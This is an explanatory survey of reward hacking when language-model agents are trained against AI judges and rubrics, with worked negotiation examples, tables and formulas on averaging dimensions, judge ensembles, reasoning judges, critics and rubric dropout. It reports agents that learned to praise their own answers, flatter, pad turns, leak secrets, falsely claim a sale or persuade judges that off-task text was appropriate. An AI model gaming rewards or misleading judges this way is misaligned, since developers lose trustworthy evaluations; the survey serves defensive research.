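The nearest evidence is in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Wang, Hao and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow instructions and answer health questions. A judge scored each answer against a rubric, and the reward included a bonus of 0.5 whenever the answer had one chosen feature. In six of eight settings, the agent learned to collect the bonus while its score without the bonus levelled off or fell. In the other two, it never learned to collect the bonus, perhaps because the feature was too rare for it to discover.

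The bonus was the same size in every case, but exploitation began as early as step 68 and as late as step 478, with the latest start when the bonus was for praising one's own answer. Early in training, the odds of finding self-praise in a successful answer were only a little over half the odds of finding it in an unsuccessful one. Exploitation began by step 116 for features that were about as common in successes as in failures, such as certain words or good wishes. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that training reinforces a feature along with the good answers it appears in. If so, exposure may underestimate the exploitation of behaviours that accompany real success, such as warm language when comforting a friend, and overestimate the exploitation of false claims, which by definition accompany failure.

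### Behaviours too rare to sample

Lyu and colleagues had to plant their patterns, so their study can't show which flaws would emerge in an ordinary agent. It also covered only one small model, 300 training steps and patterns that were already known.

Eshuijs and colleagues planted no weakness and sampled 100 replies from each model in each setting before training. They concluded that the replies did not predict which models would later learn to encourage harm, though a sample that small can easily miss a rare behaviour. A separate sycophancy benchmark was a better predictor in the general advice setting, where models it rated as less sycophantic became less harmful (a rank correlation of −0.87). In the therapy setting, its ratings had no significant relation to the outcome.

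The research group EleutherAI has tried to estimate how likely such rare behaviours are without waiting for them to occur. It fine-tuned a copy of the model on exploits and had the copy write reasoning that leads up to one. The original model then continued from that reasoning, which made the exploit more likely, and the group corrected for how unlikely the original model was to reason that way unprompted. Early in training, the estimates were too low by orders of magnitude, so a developer shouldn't rule out a behaviour because its estimated rate is tiny.

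## Building the reward from several dimensions and explicit criteria

A developer who knows which behaviours a judge overrates can try to design a reward in which no single scoring error has much effect. The developer can average the scores for several dimensions, so that a reply must do more than appear to achieve the goal, or replace broad scores with specific yes-or-no questions. Either change can reduce the reward for one exploit and increase it for another.

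### Crediting each utterance in hindsight

Sotopia-RL averages three dimensions. Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o play both characters in 100 scenarios, score the finished episodes and rate how much each utterance had mattered, from 0 for no effect to 3 for a significant one. If $G$ is the episode's score and $A$ is the importance rating, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the utterance earns

$$r = G \times A$$

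Because GPT-4o is given the whole episode, it can consider the partner's response. Its instructions are to give a low goal rating to an utterance that led the partner to refuse. Once the agent has reached its goal, no later utterance should get more than 1, which should limit the credit for pleasantries after a deal. But the instructions also tell GPT-4o to consider only how critical an utterance was to the goal and to ignore its quality, so a lie about a rival dealer that secured the sale would get full credit.

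Suppose the buyer says, "I can pay cash and collect it today. Would you take $80?" The episode as a whole scores 9 for the goal, 3 for the relationship and 6 for knowledge. GPT-4o rates the importance of this utterance as 2 out of 3 for the goal and 1 out of 3 for the other two dimensions, so it earns 6, 1 and 2 points. The dimensions have different ranges, so Yu and colleagues rescale each one before averaging:

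$$\tilde r_d = \frac{r_d - \min(r_d)}{\max(r_d) - \min(r_d)}$$

If rewards in the training data run from 0 to 10 for the goal and knowledge and from −5 to 5 for the relationship, the buyer's offer gets 0.6, 0.2 and 0.6, an average of 0.47. (The minimum and maximum have to come from many episodes. Within a single episode $G$ would cancel out, and a helpful line in a failed negotiation would earn as much as one in a successful negotiation.)

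The reward model that learns to predict these averages scores a message before the partner answers, so it must predict the partner's reaction from the wording. If the buyer falsely announces a sale, the seller's protest comes too late to affect the reward.

*SocialRL* mentions a different way of dividing the credit, SAVOIR, which uses Shapley values. These measure how much the expected result changes when an utterance is added to different combinations of the others. A thank-you that changes nothing should get no credit, unless the estimate of the expected result is biased towards longer conversations.

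### What averaging does to an exploit

Averaging weakens an error that affects only one dimension. The table compares the buyer's cash offer with two alternatives, using invented scores:

| Buyer's utterance | Goal | Relationship | Knowledge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash offer | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.47 |
| False claim that the seller has agreed | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.50 |
| Cash offer with added flattery | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.53 |

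If training rewarded the goal alone, the false claim would score 0.4 higher than the honest offer, and flattery would gain nothing. When the reward is the average of the dimensions, the false claim's lead shrinks to 0.03, but the flattering offer now scores highest. If the judge overrates flattery on the relationship dimension, adding that dimension lets the model exploit flattery instead of the false claim.

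Averaging the three dimensions doesn't reduce an error they all share. If the judge adds 0.1 to every score for a long turn, the average also rises by 0.1. This risk is plausible because a longer turn has more room for arguments, kind words and questions. The agent trained on three dimensions also wrote the longest turns of the four agents that Yu and colleagues measured.

### How much the extra dimensions helped

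Yu and colleagues tried many versions of the reward. GPT-4o scored the resulting agents in conversations with the agent that had only imitated GPT-4o:

| Reward used in training | Goal score, hard scenarios | Goal score, all scenarios | Secret score, all scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 6.76 | 7.80 | −0.09 |
| Goal | 7.21 | 8.11 | −0.06 |
| Relationship | 7.24 | 8.33 | −0.03 |
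| Knowledge | 6.93 | 7.76 | −0.03 |
| Believability | 6.93 | 7.94 | −0.03 |
| Goal, knowledge and relationship, equal weights | 7.81 | 8.57 | −0.61 |
| Same three, weights 1:1:2 | 7.27 | 8.35 | −0.74 |
| Same three, weights 1:2:1 | 7.41 | 8.45 | −1.18 |
| Same three, weights 2:1:1 | 7.05 | 8.12 | −1.31 |
| Same three plus believability, equal weights | 6.30 | 7.11 | −0.08 |

On the hard scenarios, the advantage of rewarding three dimensions over the goal alone depends heavily on weighting them equally. Doubling the weight of one dimension lowered the score to between 7.05 and 7.41, roughly the same as with the goal alone. Across all scenarios, the three-dimension agents scored 8.12 to 8.57, compared with 8.11 for the goal alone. Yu and colleagues report one result for each design, so chance variation in training could explain some of these differences.

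Adding believability lowered the hard-scenario score to 6.30, below the score of the agent that only imitated GPT-4o. Yu and colleagues suggest that believability has little to do with reaching goals and interferes with the reward model. But rewarding believability alone produced a higher score, 6.93, and the agent rewarded for all four dimensions became slightly less believable (8.78 compared with 9.01). The reward model may have learned mostly noise from the believability scores, which barely differed between agents, or this training run may have gone badly.

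The timing of the ratings made a bigger difference. The trained agent scored 6.69 on the hard scenarios when GPT-4o rated utterances during the conversation, without access to later turns, and 7.81 when GPT-4o rated them afterwards. During the conversation, GPT-4o can only judge an offer by how promising it sounds, so it also rewards offers the partner later refuses. Giving every utterance the episode's full goal score lowered the agent's score further, to 5.61, presumably because it rewarded useless turns as much as decisive ones.

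Even with hindsight, GPT-4o's ratings aren't fully reliable. Four people rated the utterances in 20 episodes. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.64 to 0.77, while their ratings correlated with one another at 0.72 to 0.93.

Yu and colleagues also used their reward models to pick the best of several replies written by the imitation agent. On the hard scenarios, the three-dimension model's picks led to a goal score of 6.85, hardly better than the agent's usual 6.76, while the goal-only model's picks led to 6.97. The three-dimension model's advantage therefore appeared only after training. Training may have produced good replies that the imitation agent never writes, or it could equally have produced replies that GPT-4o overrates. We can't tell which from these scores, because GPT-4o supplied both them and the training labels.

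### A dimension left out of the reward

None of these rewards included secret-keeping. For the agent trained on goal, knowledge and relationship, the secret score across all scenarios fell from −0.09 to −0.61, and with one of the other weightings it fell to −1.31. If each leak lowers a conversation's score by 5 points, these averages correspond to leaks in about 3, 22 and 47 of 180 test conversations. The true numbers may be higher if GPT-4o fails to penalize leaks, as the original GPT-4 judge often did.

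The cause is unclear. People often build rapport by sharing something personal. In one of Yu and colleagues' example dialogues, the trained agent plays a pharmacist who tells an anxious student that he dresses up his dog when he feels anxious. An agent that shares personal details more often will sometimes reveal something it was supposed to keep private. However, the agent rewarded only for the relationship and the agent rewarded only for knowledge both leaked very little. Longer turns may also have contributed, since they give a character more chances to say too much.

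An overall average would have hidden the problem, because the mean of all seven SOTOPIA dimensions rose from 3.55 to 3.94 even though the leaks reduced it by about 0.07. The trained agent also did no worse than the imitation agent on Yu and colleagues' safety tests of toxic language and answers to moral questions, but neither test involves keeping a secret. Developers should therefore look at every dimension separately, especially those that the reward leaves out.

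The obvious remedy is to include secrets in the reward, which Jiang and colleagues did by rewarding all seven dimensions. Their agent's secret score stayed near zero, but so did the scores of the untrained model and a Sotopia-RL agent in the same test, so this is only weak evidence that the reward helped. Their conversations also ended after five turns per participant, which left less time for an agent to reveal a secret.

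### Yes-or-no criteria for every turn

*SocialRL* replaces broad ratings of each turn with specific criteria. Wang and colleagues give a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model the scenario, the conversation so far and the agent's latest reply. The model writes two to four criteria for each of six dimensions, decides whether the reply passes each one, and gives a one-sentence reason. Each dimension's score is the share of its criteria that the reply passes.

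Two dimensions, goal advancement and strategic positioning, concern the goal. Relational attunement covers tact and the partner's feelings, and persona consistency covers whether the reply suits the character. The remaining two are contextual coherence and turn quality, which includes avoiding padding and needless stalling.

The same Qwen model sets the weights, which add up to 1, with no dimension weighted above 0.5. It gives more weight to rapport, persona and coherence early in a conversation, and to the goal and strategy in the middle. Near the end, it balances closing the matter against preserving the relationship.

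Suppose the buyer says halfway through the negotiation, "It's a lovely chair, and you've obviously looked after it. Could you go a little lower?" The reply asks for a discount but names no price, so it passes one of two criteria for goal advancement. It keeps the seller talking but gives no reason for a discount, so it also passes one of two for strategy. It passes everything else. With weights of 0.2 each for goal advancement, strategy and relational attunement, 0.15 each for persona and coherence, and 0.1 for turn quality, its score is

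$$0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.15 + 0.15 + 0.1 = 0.8$$

Wang and colleagues multiply this by 0.3 to get the turn's reward. On the last turn they add the outcome reward, which is 1 if the judge finds that the agent reached its goal and 0 if not.

These criteria are much easier for a person to check than a score of 7 out of 10. "The buyer names a price" is either true or false of a reply, and the judge's reason shows what it relied on. If people and the judge disagree, the developer can see which criterion they disagree on and rewrite the instructions that produced that criterion. The developer can also measure how often the judge wrongly passes a particular kind of criterion, which is the false-positive rate needed to estimate exposure. But at 12 to 24 criteria per turn, a ten-turn conversation has at least 120 verdicts, so people can check only a sample. The criteria also change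 from turn to turn, so the developer has to group similar ones before measuring any trend.

### Which parts of SocialRL's reward mattered

Wang and colleagues removed parts of the reward and tested the resulting agents with GPT-5.5 as partner. Relationship change runs from −1 to 1:

| Training reward | Goal achieved | Relationship change |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 52.5% | 0.458 |
| Outcome only | 53.2% | 0.460 |
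| Full reward | 63.3% | 0.516 |
| Without goal advancement | 55.3% | 0.486 |
| Without strategic positioning | 56.1% | 0.479 |
| Without relational attunement | 61.8% | 0.401 |
| Equal weights throughout | 58.7% | 0.472 |
| Best fixed weights from a search | 60.9% | 0.468 |

The turn-by-turn criteria account for almost the whole gain. This is encouraging because a Qwen model scored the turns, while a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, judged the outcomes and required a quotation in which the partner agrees. An agent that had only learned to get high scores from the Qwen model would not necessarily have met that requirement.

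Omitting relational attunement had much the same effect as omitting secrets from Sotopia-RL. The agent still reached its goal in 61.8% of episodes, but its relationship score fell below the untrained model's. Both results suggest that an agent trained hard on some dimensions can get worse on a related one that the reward omits.

The changing weights beat the best fixed ones by 2.4 percentage points. Wang and colleagues repeated each evaluation five times, but this doesn't show how much the result would vary if they trained the agent again.

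### Rewards for prolonging the conversation

Adding up rewards turn by turn creates an incentive of its own. *SocialRL* discounts each later reward by a factor of 0.95 per turn. If every reply scores 0.8 and so earns 0.24, a buyer who gets the chair on turn $T$ collects

$$0.24 \times \frac{1 - 0.95^{T}}{0.05} + 0.95^{T-1}$$

This comes to 1.90 for a success on turn 5 and 2.56 for a success on turn 10. Ten pleasant turns that end in failure score 1.93, slightly more than the success on turn 5.

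Stalling should fail some criteria, and the higher success rate shows that it did not come to dominate the agent's behavior. But turn quality is only part of the reward, and a judge that misses stalling would reward the agent for it. Dividing the sum of the turn rewards by the number of turns would remove the bonus for length. A developer who keeps the sum should watch whether successful conversations get longer during training.

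The Qwen model writes the criteria and sets the weights after it has read the reply, so the reply can influence the standard it is judged by. A very warm reply may prompt criteria about warmth, which it then meets. Writing the criteria before the agent speaks would prevent this, although the model might then fail to anticipate an unusual but good reply.

### Poor turns in successful episodes

If the judge scores only the whole episode, a bad turn can be rewarded because the episode ended well. Suppose the buyer lapses into another language for one turn but still gets the chair for $80. Training on the final reward then makes that lapse more likely too. Jiang and colleagues encountered this problem in SOTOPIA and in Werewolf, a game of hidden identities. One team always wins in Werewolf, so the winners' bad turns are always rewarded.

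Their remedy is to have GPT-5 check whether each turn sounds natural for the character, shows at least some reasoning, follows the format, and avoids faults such as repeating the instructions or mixing languages. A turn that fails gets a turn-level reward of zero, however well the episode ends.

As described, however, the rule would also raise the signal for a bad turn in a failed episode from negative to zero. An agent that was already losing could then score higher by writing nonsense than by making a sensible but unsuccessful offer. Applying the rule only to positive signals, or subtracting a fixed amount for a failed check, would avoid this.

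Jiang and colleagues report that training failed easily and produced little of value without their protective measures. In addition to using the check, they first trained the model on good example conversations, and they stopped training when many turns failed the check or the model's output became increasingly random. They don't report results with each measure removed separately, so the check's contribution is unknown. The check also addresses only the crudest exploits, since anything that sounds natural can pass.

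### How agents hack explicit criteria

A list of criteria still only approximates what the developer wants, and the judge can apply it wrongly. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, which added a bonus for features such as self-praise, shows how much harm this can do. Wang, Hao and colleagues dated the start of hacking to the training step at which the scores with and without the bonus had diverged and the rewarded feature had become common in high-scoring answers.

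After that point, the feature's frequency usually rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps. The exception was a rigid output format, which the untrained model could produce on request only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

Separate tests showed the damage. On a health benchmark, the untrained model scored 42.8 and a model trained without the bonus scored 47.4. The model that learned to praise its own answers scored 36.1, lower than before training. On an instruction-following benchmark, the corresponding scores were 31.7, 33.3 and 23.7. But on a general benchmark in which a language model compares answers, the self-praising model trained on instructions scored 10.5, while the model trained without the bonus scored 8.5. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that the comparing model rewarded the same habits.

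The bias in these experiments was added deliberately, so the results can't show how often ordinary judges have a bias this easy to exploit. They do show that a detailed rubric offers little protection if the judge also rewards something outside it.

Wang, Hao and colleagues also built an agent to detect hacking using only prompts, answers and visible scores. It compares early answers with late ones and searches for the point where they changed. Across six runs, its best version's estimate of when hacking began was off by an average of 20 steps. Simpler monitors that examined each step in isolation raised no alarm in three of the runs. For a social agent, the equivalent would be to compare transcripts of the same scenario from different stages of training, instead of looking only for strange lines in the latest ones.

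### Misapplied criteria and missing criteria

Even without a planted bias, agents learn to satisfy the judge more than the rubric it applies. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as judge. Every 25 training steps, they counted the criteria that the judge had newly marked as satisfied but that three frontier models unanimously rejected.

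With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the rejected share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The better judge reduced the problem considerably but did not eliminate it.

The 53,447 wrongly credited criteria fell into recognisable groups, in similar proportions for both judges. In about a third of cases, the criterion had two parts and the answer satisfied only one. In a chair sale, a judge might pass "the buyer names a price and the seller accepts it" when the buyer has only made an offer. In 18%, the judge inferred something the answer never stated, for example by reading a friend's "maybe" as a yes. In 21%, the judge accepted an answer that was on topic but lacked the required claim. Splitting compound criteria and requiring the judge to quote the exact words that satisfy each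 one might reduce these errors.

Better judging can't make up for a rubric that omits something important. Mahmoud and colleagues had frontier models compare answers from the medical model trained with the stronger judge with those from the untrained model. The frontier models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher on completeness, but 0.85 lower on factual correctness and 2.91 lower on conciseness.

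The rubrics probably explain this. About 90% of their weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% went to avoiding faults or being correct. Training raised the share of presence criteria that were satisfied from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for the other criteria fell slightly. A longer answer can satisfy more presence criteria even if it also contains more mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues stress that this is a correlation, and the judges without a rubric could also be biased.

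A social rubric can easily have the same imbalance. The criteria "acknowledges the seller's feelings", "gives a reason for the price" and "suggests a compromise" all reward adding another sentence. *SocialRL*'s turn-quality dimension works against this, but it typically has only about a tenth of the weight in the fixed schedules that Wang and colleagues tested.

### Varying the criteria during training

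An agent has more opportunity to exploit a criterion that carries the same reward at every training step. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) therefore removed a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each step. They scored all answers to the same question on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO could still compare them fairly.

They trained Qwen models on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as judge, and regularly had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score the models' answers to questions from other benchmarks. The score Claude gave the largest science model, which has 8 billion parameters, peaked near step 200. By step 600, it had fallen 21.5 points without dropout and 16.4 points with 50% dropout.

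Dropout slowed the decline but did not prevent it. Stopping training at the peak would have helped more, since the science model without dropout reached 67.5% at its best, while the model with 50% dropout averaged 57.4% over steps 400 to 600. But a developer can stop at the right time only by regularly checking the agent with something better than the training judge, because they could not tell from GPT-4o-mini's scores that quality had peaked.

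It is uncertain why dropout helps. On average it changes only the scale of the advantages, so it works by adding noise. The noise is greatest for an answer whose lead depends on a single criterion, which may keep the agent from relying on one trick. Yang and colleagues offer this explanation only as an intuition.

Randomly removing criteria has less effect when some are near-duplicates. If three criteria all reward warmth and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues found that removing similar criteria as a group improved results further. *SocialRL* already varies its criteria by writing new ones for every turn, but differently worded criteria can still reward warmth each time. Neither method can make up for a criterion that nobody thought to include.

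### Limiting what the judge sees and what a good score can buy

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) proposes three principles for making criteria harder to exploit: using rules wherever possible, showing the judge only the evidence each criterion requires, and preserving the distinctions between criteria when combining them. It also handles critical violations, such as repetitive text, separately.

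In the chair sale, a price rule covers the first principle. To decide whether the seller consented, the judge could read the buyer's offers and the seller's replies, but not the buyer's announcement that they have a deal. The judge needs the offers because a reply like "Fine, have it your way" can't be understood without the offer before it.

Some failures should also limit the total reward instead of just lowering an average. Suppose the reward is the average of four scores between 0 and 1, and revealing a secret lowers the secret score from 1 to 0.5. The leak lowers the reward by 0.125, so an agent still gains if it raises its other three scores by a total of more than 0.5. If any leak reduces the whole reward to zero, the other scores can't make up for it. But this rule also makes the judge's mistakes more harmful. A false alarm gives a good conversation zero reward, and if the judge recognises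 only blatant leaks, the agent learns to hint at the secret instead.

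## Using several judges and judges built to find faults

If one judge wrongly flags a leak, other judges scoring the same episode may not, and averaging all their scores reduces the effect of the mistake. Averaging helps less when the judges often make the same mistakes.

### How much error an average removes

Suppose each of $K$ judges gives an episode its true quality plus an error. The errors average zero and have variance $\sigma^2$, and any two judges' errors have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the average score's error is

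$$\frac{K\sigma^2 + K(K-1)\rho\sigma^2}{K^2} = \sigma^2\left[\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}\right]$$

With five judges and a correlation of 0.6, the variance is $\sigma^2(0.6 + 0.08) = 0.68\sigma^2$, compared with $0.2\sigma^2$ if the errors were independent. The typical error (the square root of the variance) is only 18% lower than with one judge. The five judges reduce the variance about as much as 1.5 independent judges would ($1/0.68 \approx 1.5$), and adding more judges cannot bring it below $0.6\sigma^2$.

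The 0.6 is only an illustration. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences were logically related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports the same statistic for 21 combinations of model and prompt that checked shopping data, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) for ten judges choosing the better of two answers:

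| Source | Judges | Average error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |

In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a judge from a new family helps more than adding a new prompt. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that the second judge reduced bias the most and that judges beyond the third added little.

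A panel may not outperform its best member. Kohli's panel was right on 72.0% of items in one dataset, and its best judge was right on 71.8%. In two other datasets the best judge led by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, although the comparison favors that judge because it was chosen after the results were known. The *SynthAVE* panel outperformed all its members. Agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems, since Kohli's nine judges were wrong on 9% of the items on which they all agreed.

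None of these tasks involved social goals, so a developer would have to measure the correlation on its own episodes by subtracting human ratings from each judge's scores and correlating the differences. This overstates the correlation if the human ratings are noisy, because every judge seems too generous on an episode that a rater happens to score too low. Afrin and Shihab (2026) calculate this effect in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. If the judges' errors are independent with variance 1 and the human ratings have a noise variance of 0.5, the judges' errors will appear to have a correlation of 0.33. A developer can avoid this by using two separate groups of raters and subtracting one group's ratings from the first judge's scores and the other group's from the second judge's. The covariance between those differences is then free of the raters' noise, provided the two groups don't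 make the same mistakes.

### A bias that every judge shares

Averaging the scores of several judges, like averaging dimensions, does not remove an error they all share. If all five judges add half a point for long, polite turns, so does their average, and because the judges agree, their scores show no sign of the error. Afrin and Shihab prove that no one can detect this kind of error from the scores alone, because the judges would give the same scores if those turns really were half a point better. Detecting it requires outside evidence, such as human ratings or a record of the sale.

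Averaging judges' scores can make a shared bias easier for GRPO to learn. Suppose half the replies in a large group are long, all are equally good, and one judge adds 0.5 for length and has random errors with a standard deviation of 1. Long replies then have an average advantage about 0.48 higher than short ones. Averaging five such judges with independent errors raises the difference to about 0.98, because the random errors shrink and the length bonus does not. Real differences in quality become clearer in the same way, so this is no reason to avoid averaging, but a jury won't slow an agent's discovery of what all the judges overrate.

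Different judges are likely to share biases. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested judges for 12 kinds of bias, including length and sycophancy, and found that most had many kinds of severe bias. Using stronger models as judges helps somewhat. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), a measure of bias towards padded answers fell from 0.547 for a very small Qwen model to about 0.13 for the strongest judges.

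*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found the same limit in groups of reward models. It compared groups whose members were pretrained separately with groups whose members differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning. Both kinds of group beat a single reward model, and separate pretraining worked better. Neither eliminated reward hacking, because all members shared some errors.

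### Ways of combining the scores

The developer doesn't have to use the average. The reward could be the lowest score, a pass only if every judge approves, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. The table applies these rules to three invented episodes, using the standard deviation of the scores as the penalty:

| Episode | Five judges' scores | Mean | Minimum | All 7 or more? | Mean minus penalty |
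|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real sale at $80, which one judge misreads | 9, 9, 9, 9, 4 | 8.0 | 4 | No | 6.0 |
| False claim of a sale, which fools three judges | 9, 9, 9, 2, 2 | 6.2 | 2 | No | 2.8 |
| No sale, but long polite turns that all five overrate | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 8.0 | 8 | Yes | 8.0 |

The stricter rules greatly reduce the reward for the false claim. But they also give the failed negotiation a higher reward than the real sale, because they lower the reward when judges disagree, and the judges agree about the failure.

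The clearest drawback of requiring a unanimous pass is more false rejections, meaning good episodes that the rule fails. If each judge wrongly fails 4% of good episodes, five judges with independent errors will fail 18% of them ($1 - 0.96^5$). If the judges always err on the same episodes, the figure stays at 4%, but the four extra judges don't catch any more bad episodes. On a goal the agent rarely reaches, every reply in a GRPO group may also fail, which leaves the agent nothing to learn from in that group.

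Using the minimum lowers scores without necessarily failing any reply. If the judges' errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point, the lowest of five scores is on average 1.16 points below the true quality. GRPO cancels this drop if it is the same for all replies. If the judges disagree more about some replies than others, the drop doesn't cancel, and an agent trained on the minimum could learn to choose a bland offer over an unusual but effective one. A penalty for disagreement has the same drawback. The mean lowers the scores of good episodes least, since one mistaken judge out of five contributes only a fifth of its error, but three fooled judges can outweigh two careful ones.

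*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) measured this trade-off with 14 models that judged feedback on students' Python programs. Most individual judges accepted over 96% of valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of invalid feedback. A majority vote rejected only 19.2% of invalid feedback. When four votes to reject were enough, the panel rejected 30.9% of invalid feedback and still accepted 95.5% of valid feedback.

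Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so even with a false rejection rate of 4.5%, the veto would reject more valid items than invalid ones. Out of 1,000 items, it would reject about 42 valid ones and 23 invalid ones, and would let through 52 invalid ones. Jain and colleagues also needed human labels to find that the best number of votes was four. A developer would have to choose that number again for social episodes, and again if training changed how often the agent failed.

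Afrin and Shihab compared several rules for combining scores by having five judges choose the best of 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. The mean picked a correct answer for 10.0% of problems. The minimum and a penalty for uncertainty each did so for 10.8%, a difference of one problem. The single judge that had looked best beforehand picked a correct answer for 7.5%. Only 3% of the model's answers were correct, so every rule had few correct answers to choose from. Using five judges did reduce how much the chosen answer's score overstated its quality.

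*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) gives the stricter rules more support. When reward models trained on data with a quarter of the labels wrong were used to pick the best of many answers, picking by the mean score eventually selected worse answers, while using the minimum score or a disagreement penalty did not. In PPO training, the two stricter rules reduced the problem but also needed a small penalty for drifting from the starting model. The stricter rules are therefore best supported when the judges don't share most of their errors, which can be the case when the errors come from mislabelled training data.

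### Judges that reason before scoring

Improving each judge is an alternative to adding more. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, compared judges that reason before scoring with judges that score immediately. They treated a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the reference judge and used its scores to train Qwen judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The reasoning judges also learned to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning. Each judge then supplied the reward for training three small models to follow general instructions, for up to 1,200 steps.

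Every agent trained with a non-reasoning judge eventually hacked it. The training judge's scores approached the maximum of 9 while the reference judge's scores fell. A larger judge only delayed this. Neither supplying rubrics written by the reference judge nor penalizing drift from the starting model prevented it.

With reasoning judges, the reference judge's scores also rose, slowly at first and then sharply after about 700 to 1,000 steps. Liu and colleagues read over 100 outputs from one agent, a Llama model, and found that it consistently avoided the task and wrote text that persuaded the judge its response was appropriate. Changing the reference judge's instructions to target this behaviour did not fix the problem. On a separate benchmark, the agent's outputs also misled GPT-4.1, which preferred its "creative writing" to a stronger Gemini model's about 90% of the time. The other two agents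 scored lower on that benchmark.

The training judge had learned to reason like the reference judge, so it may have picked up the same weaknesses, but that can't explain why GPT-4.1 was also misled. An agent trained against one judge can therefore find outputs that mislead other judges on a jury, even when the judges come from different companies.

Agreement with the reference judge before training did not predict how agents would hack a judge. The 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.878, slightly higher than the 0.859 of the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. Another 4-billion-parameter judge, which reasoned but had not imitated the reference judge's reasoning, reached 0.851, yet agents hacked it in the same way as the non-reasoning judges.

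SOTOPIA's judge writes an analysis before its score, so it is closer to a reasoning judge, but nobody trained it to reason well about social goals. A reward model that outputs a score directly, such as Sotopia-RL's, is closer to the judges that failed soonest.

### A critic that argues against the agent

When a judge is asked whether the buyer succeeded, it may accept the buyer's claim of a sale. The developer can add a critic that argues the goal was not reached. The critic might point out that the seller's last price was $90 and that the seller never accepted $80 afterward, which gives the judge a specific objection to check.

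Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model this way on mathematics problems. The same model wrote solutions and, under a different prompt, criticised them. A weaker Gemini model judged eight times whether each solution's final answer was correct. If six of the eight votes favoured the solution, its writer earned a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The judge stayed fixed during training.

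Without a critic, rewards kept rising while accuracy fell and the judge got worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. With a critic, the judge could tell them apart for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% for a model rewarded directly for correct answers. Kenton and colleagues trained the debating model with a learning rate four times lower, and only half of each batch trained it to write solutions. This slower training may partly explain why hacking was delayed, but it less obviously explains the higher peak.

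The critic can hack the judge too. In early experiments without a word limit, its criticisms became much longer, and it won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's bias toward longer text. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this but left less room for careful explanation. Kenton and colleagues also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which accuracy improved but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections.

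Spurious objections are a serious danger for social goals because a critic can find fault with almost any conversation. If a friend says she feels better, for example, the critic could object that she is only being polite. If the critic's reward rises whenever the agent's falls, the critic benefits from making that objection whether or not it is true, and the agent loses reward for good episodes. Kenton and colleagues tried one prompt that told the critic to confirm correct solutions and object only to significant flaws, but the critic's reward still depended on the judge rejecting the solution.

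In *RLAC* (2025), a critic identifies one probable error, such as a birth date in a biography, and an outside tool checks it. The critic earns a reward only if the tool confirms the error, so it is not rewarded for being persuasive. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way reached a factual accuracy score of 0.889, compared with 0.867 for a method that checked every fact, and needed 5.7 times fewer checks. In the chair sale, the critic's output could be "the seller never accepted $80", and a program could check this against the confirmed price. Like the price rules, this method works only for goals that leave a reliable record.

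Letting judges discuss an episode has had mixed results. *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025), a survey, describes systems with a critic, a defender and a grader. It reports that one debate method improved correlation with human judgments of answers and dialogue replies by roughly 10% to 16% over a single judge. *Judging with Many Minds* (2025) found that debate sharply increased several biases after the first round, and that later rounds did not reverse the increase. Both findings can be true because debate can bring scores closer to human judgments on ordinary replies while making judges easier to sway with irrelevant features. Discussion also makes the judges' errors less independent, because one persuasive mistake can spread to all of them. A developer who wants averaging to reduce variance should collect the scores before any discussion.

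### Retraining a judge on what it overrated

The developer can also search for responses that the judge overrates and train the judge to score them lower. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) automated the search by using reinforcement learning to train an attacker to write responses that one reward model scored highly and another scored very low. They then added about 1,000 pairs to the first model's training data, each marking an ordinary good response as better than one of the attacker's. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

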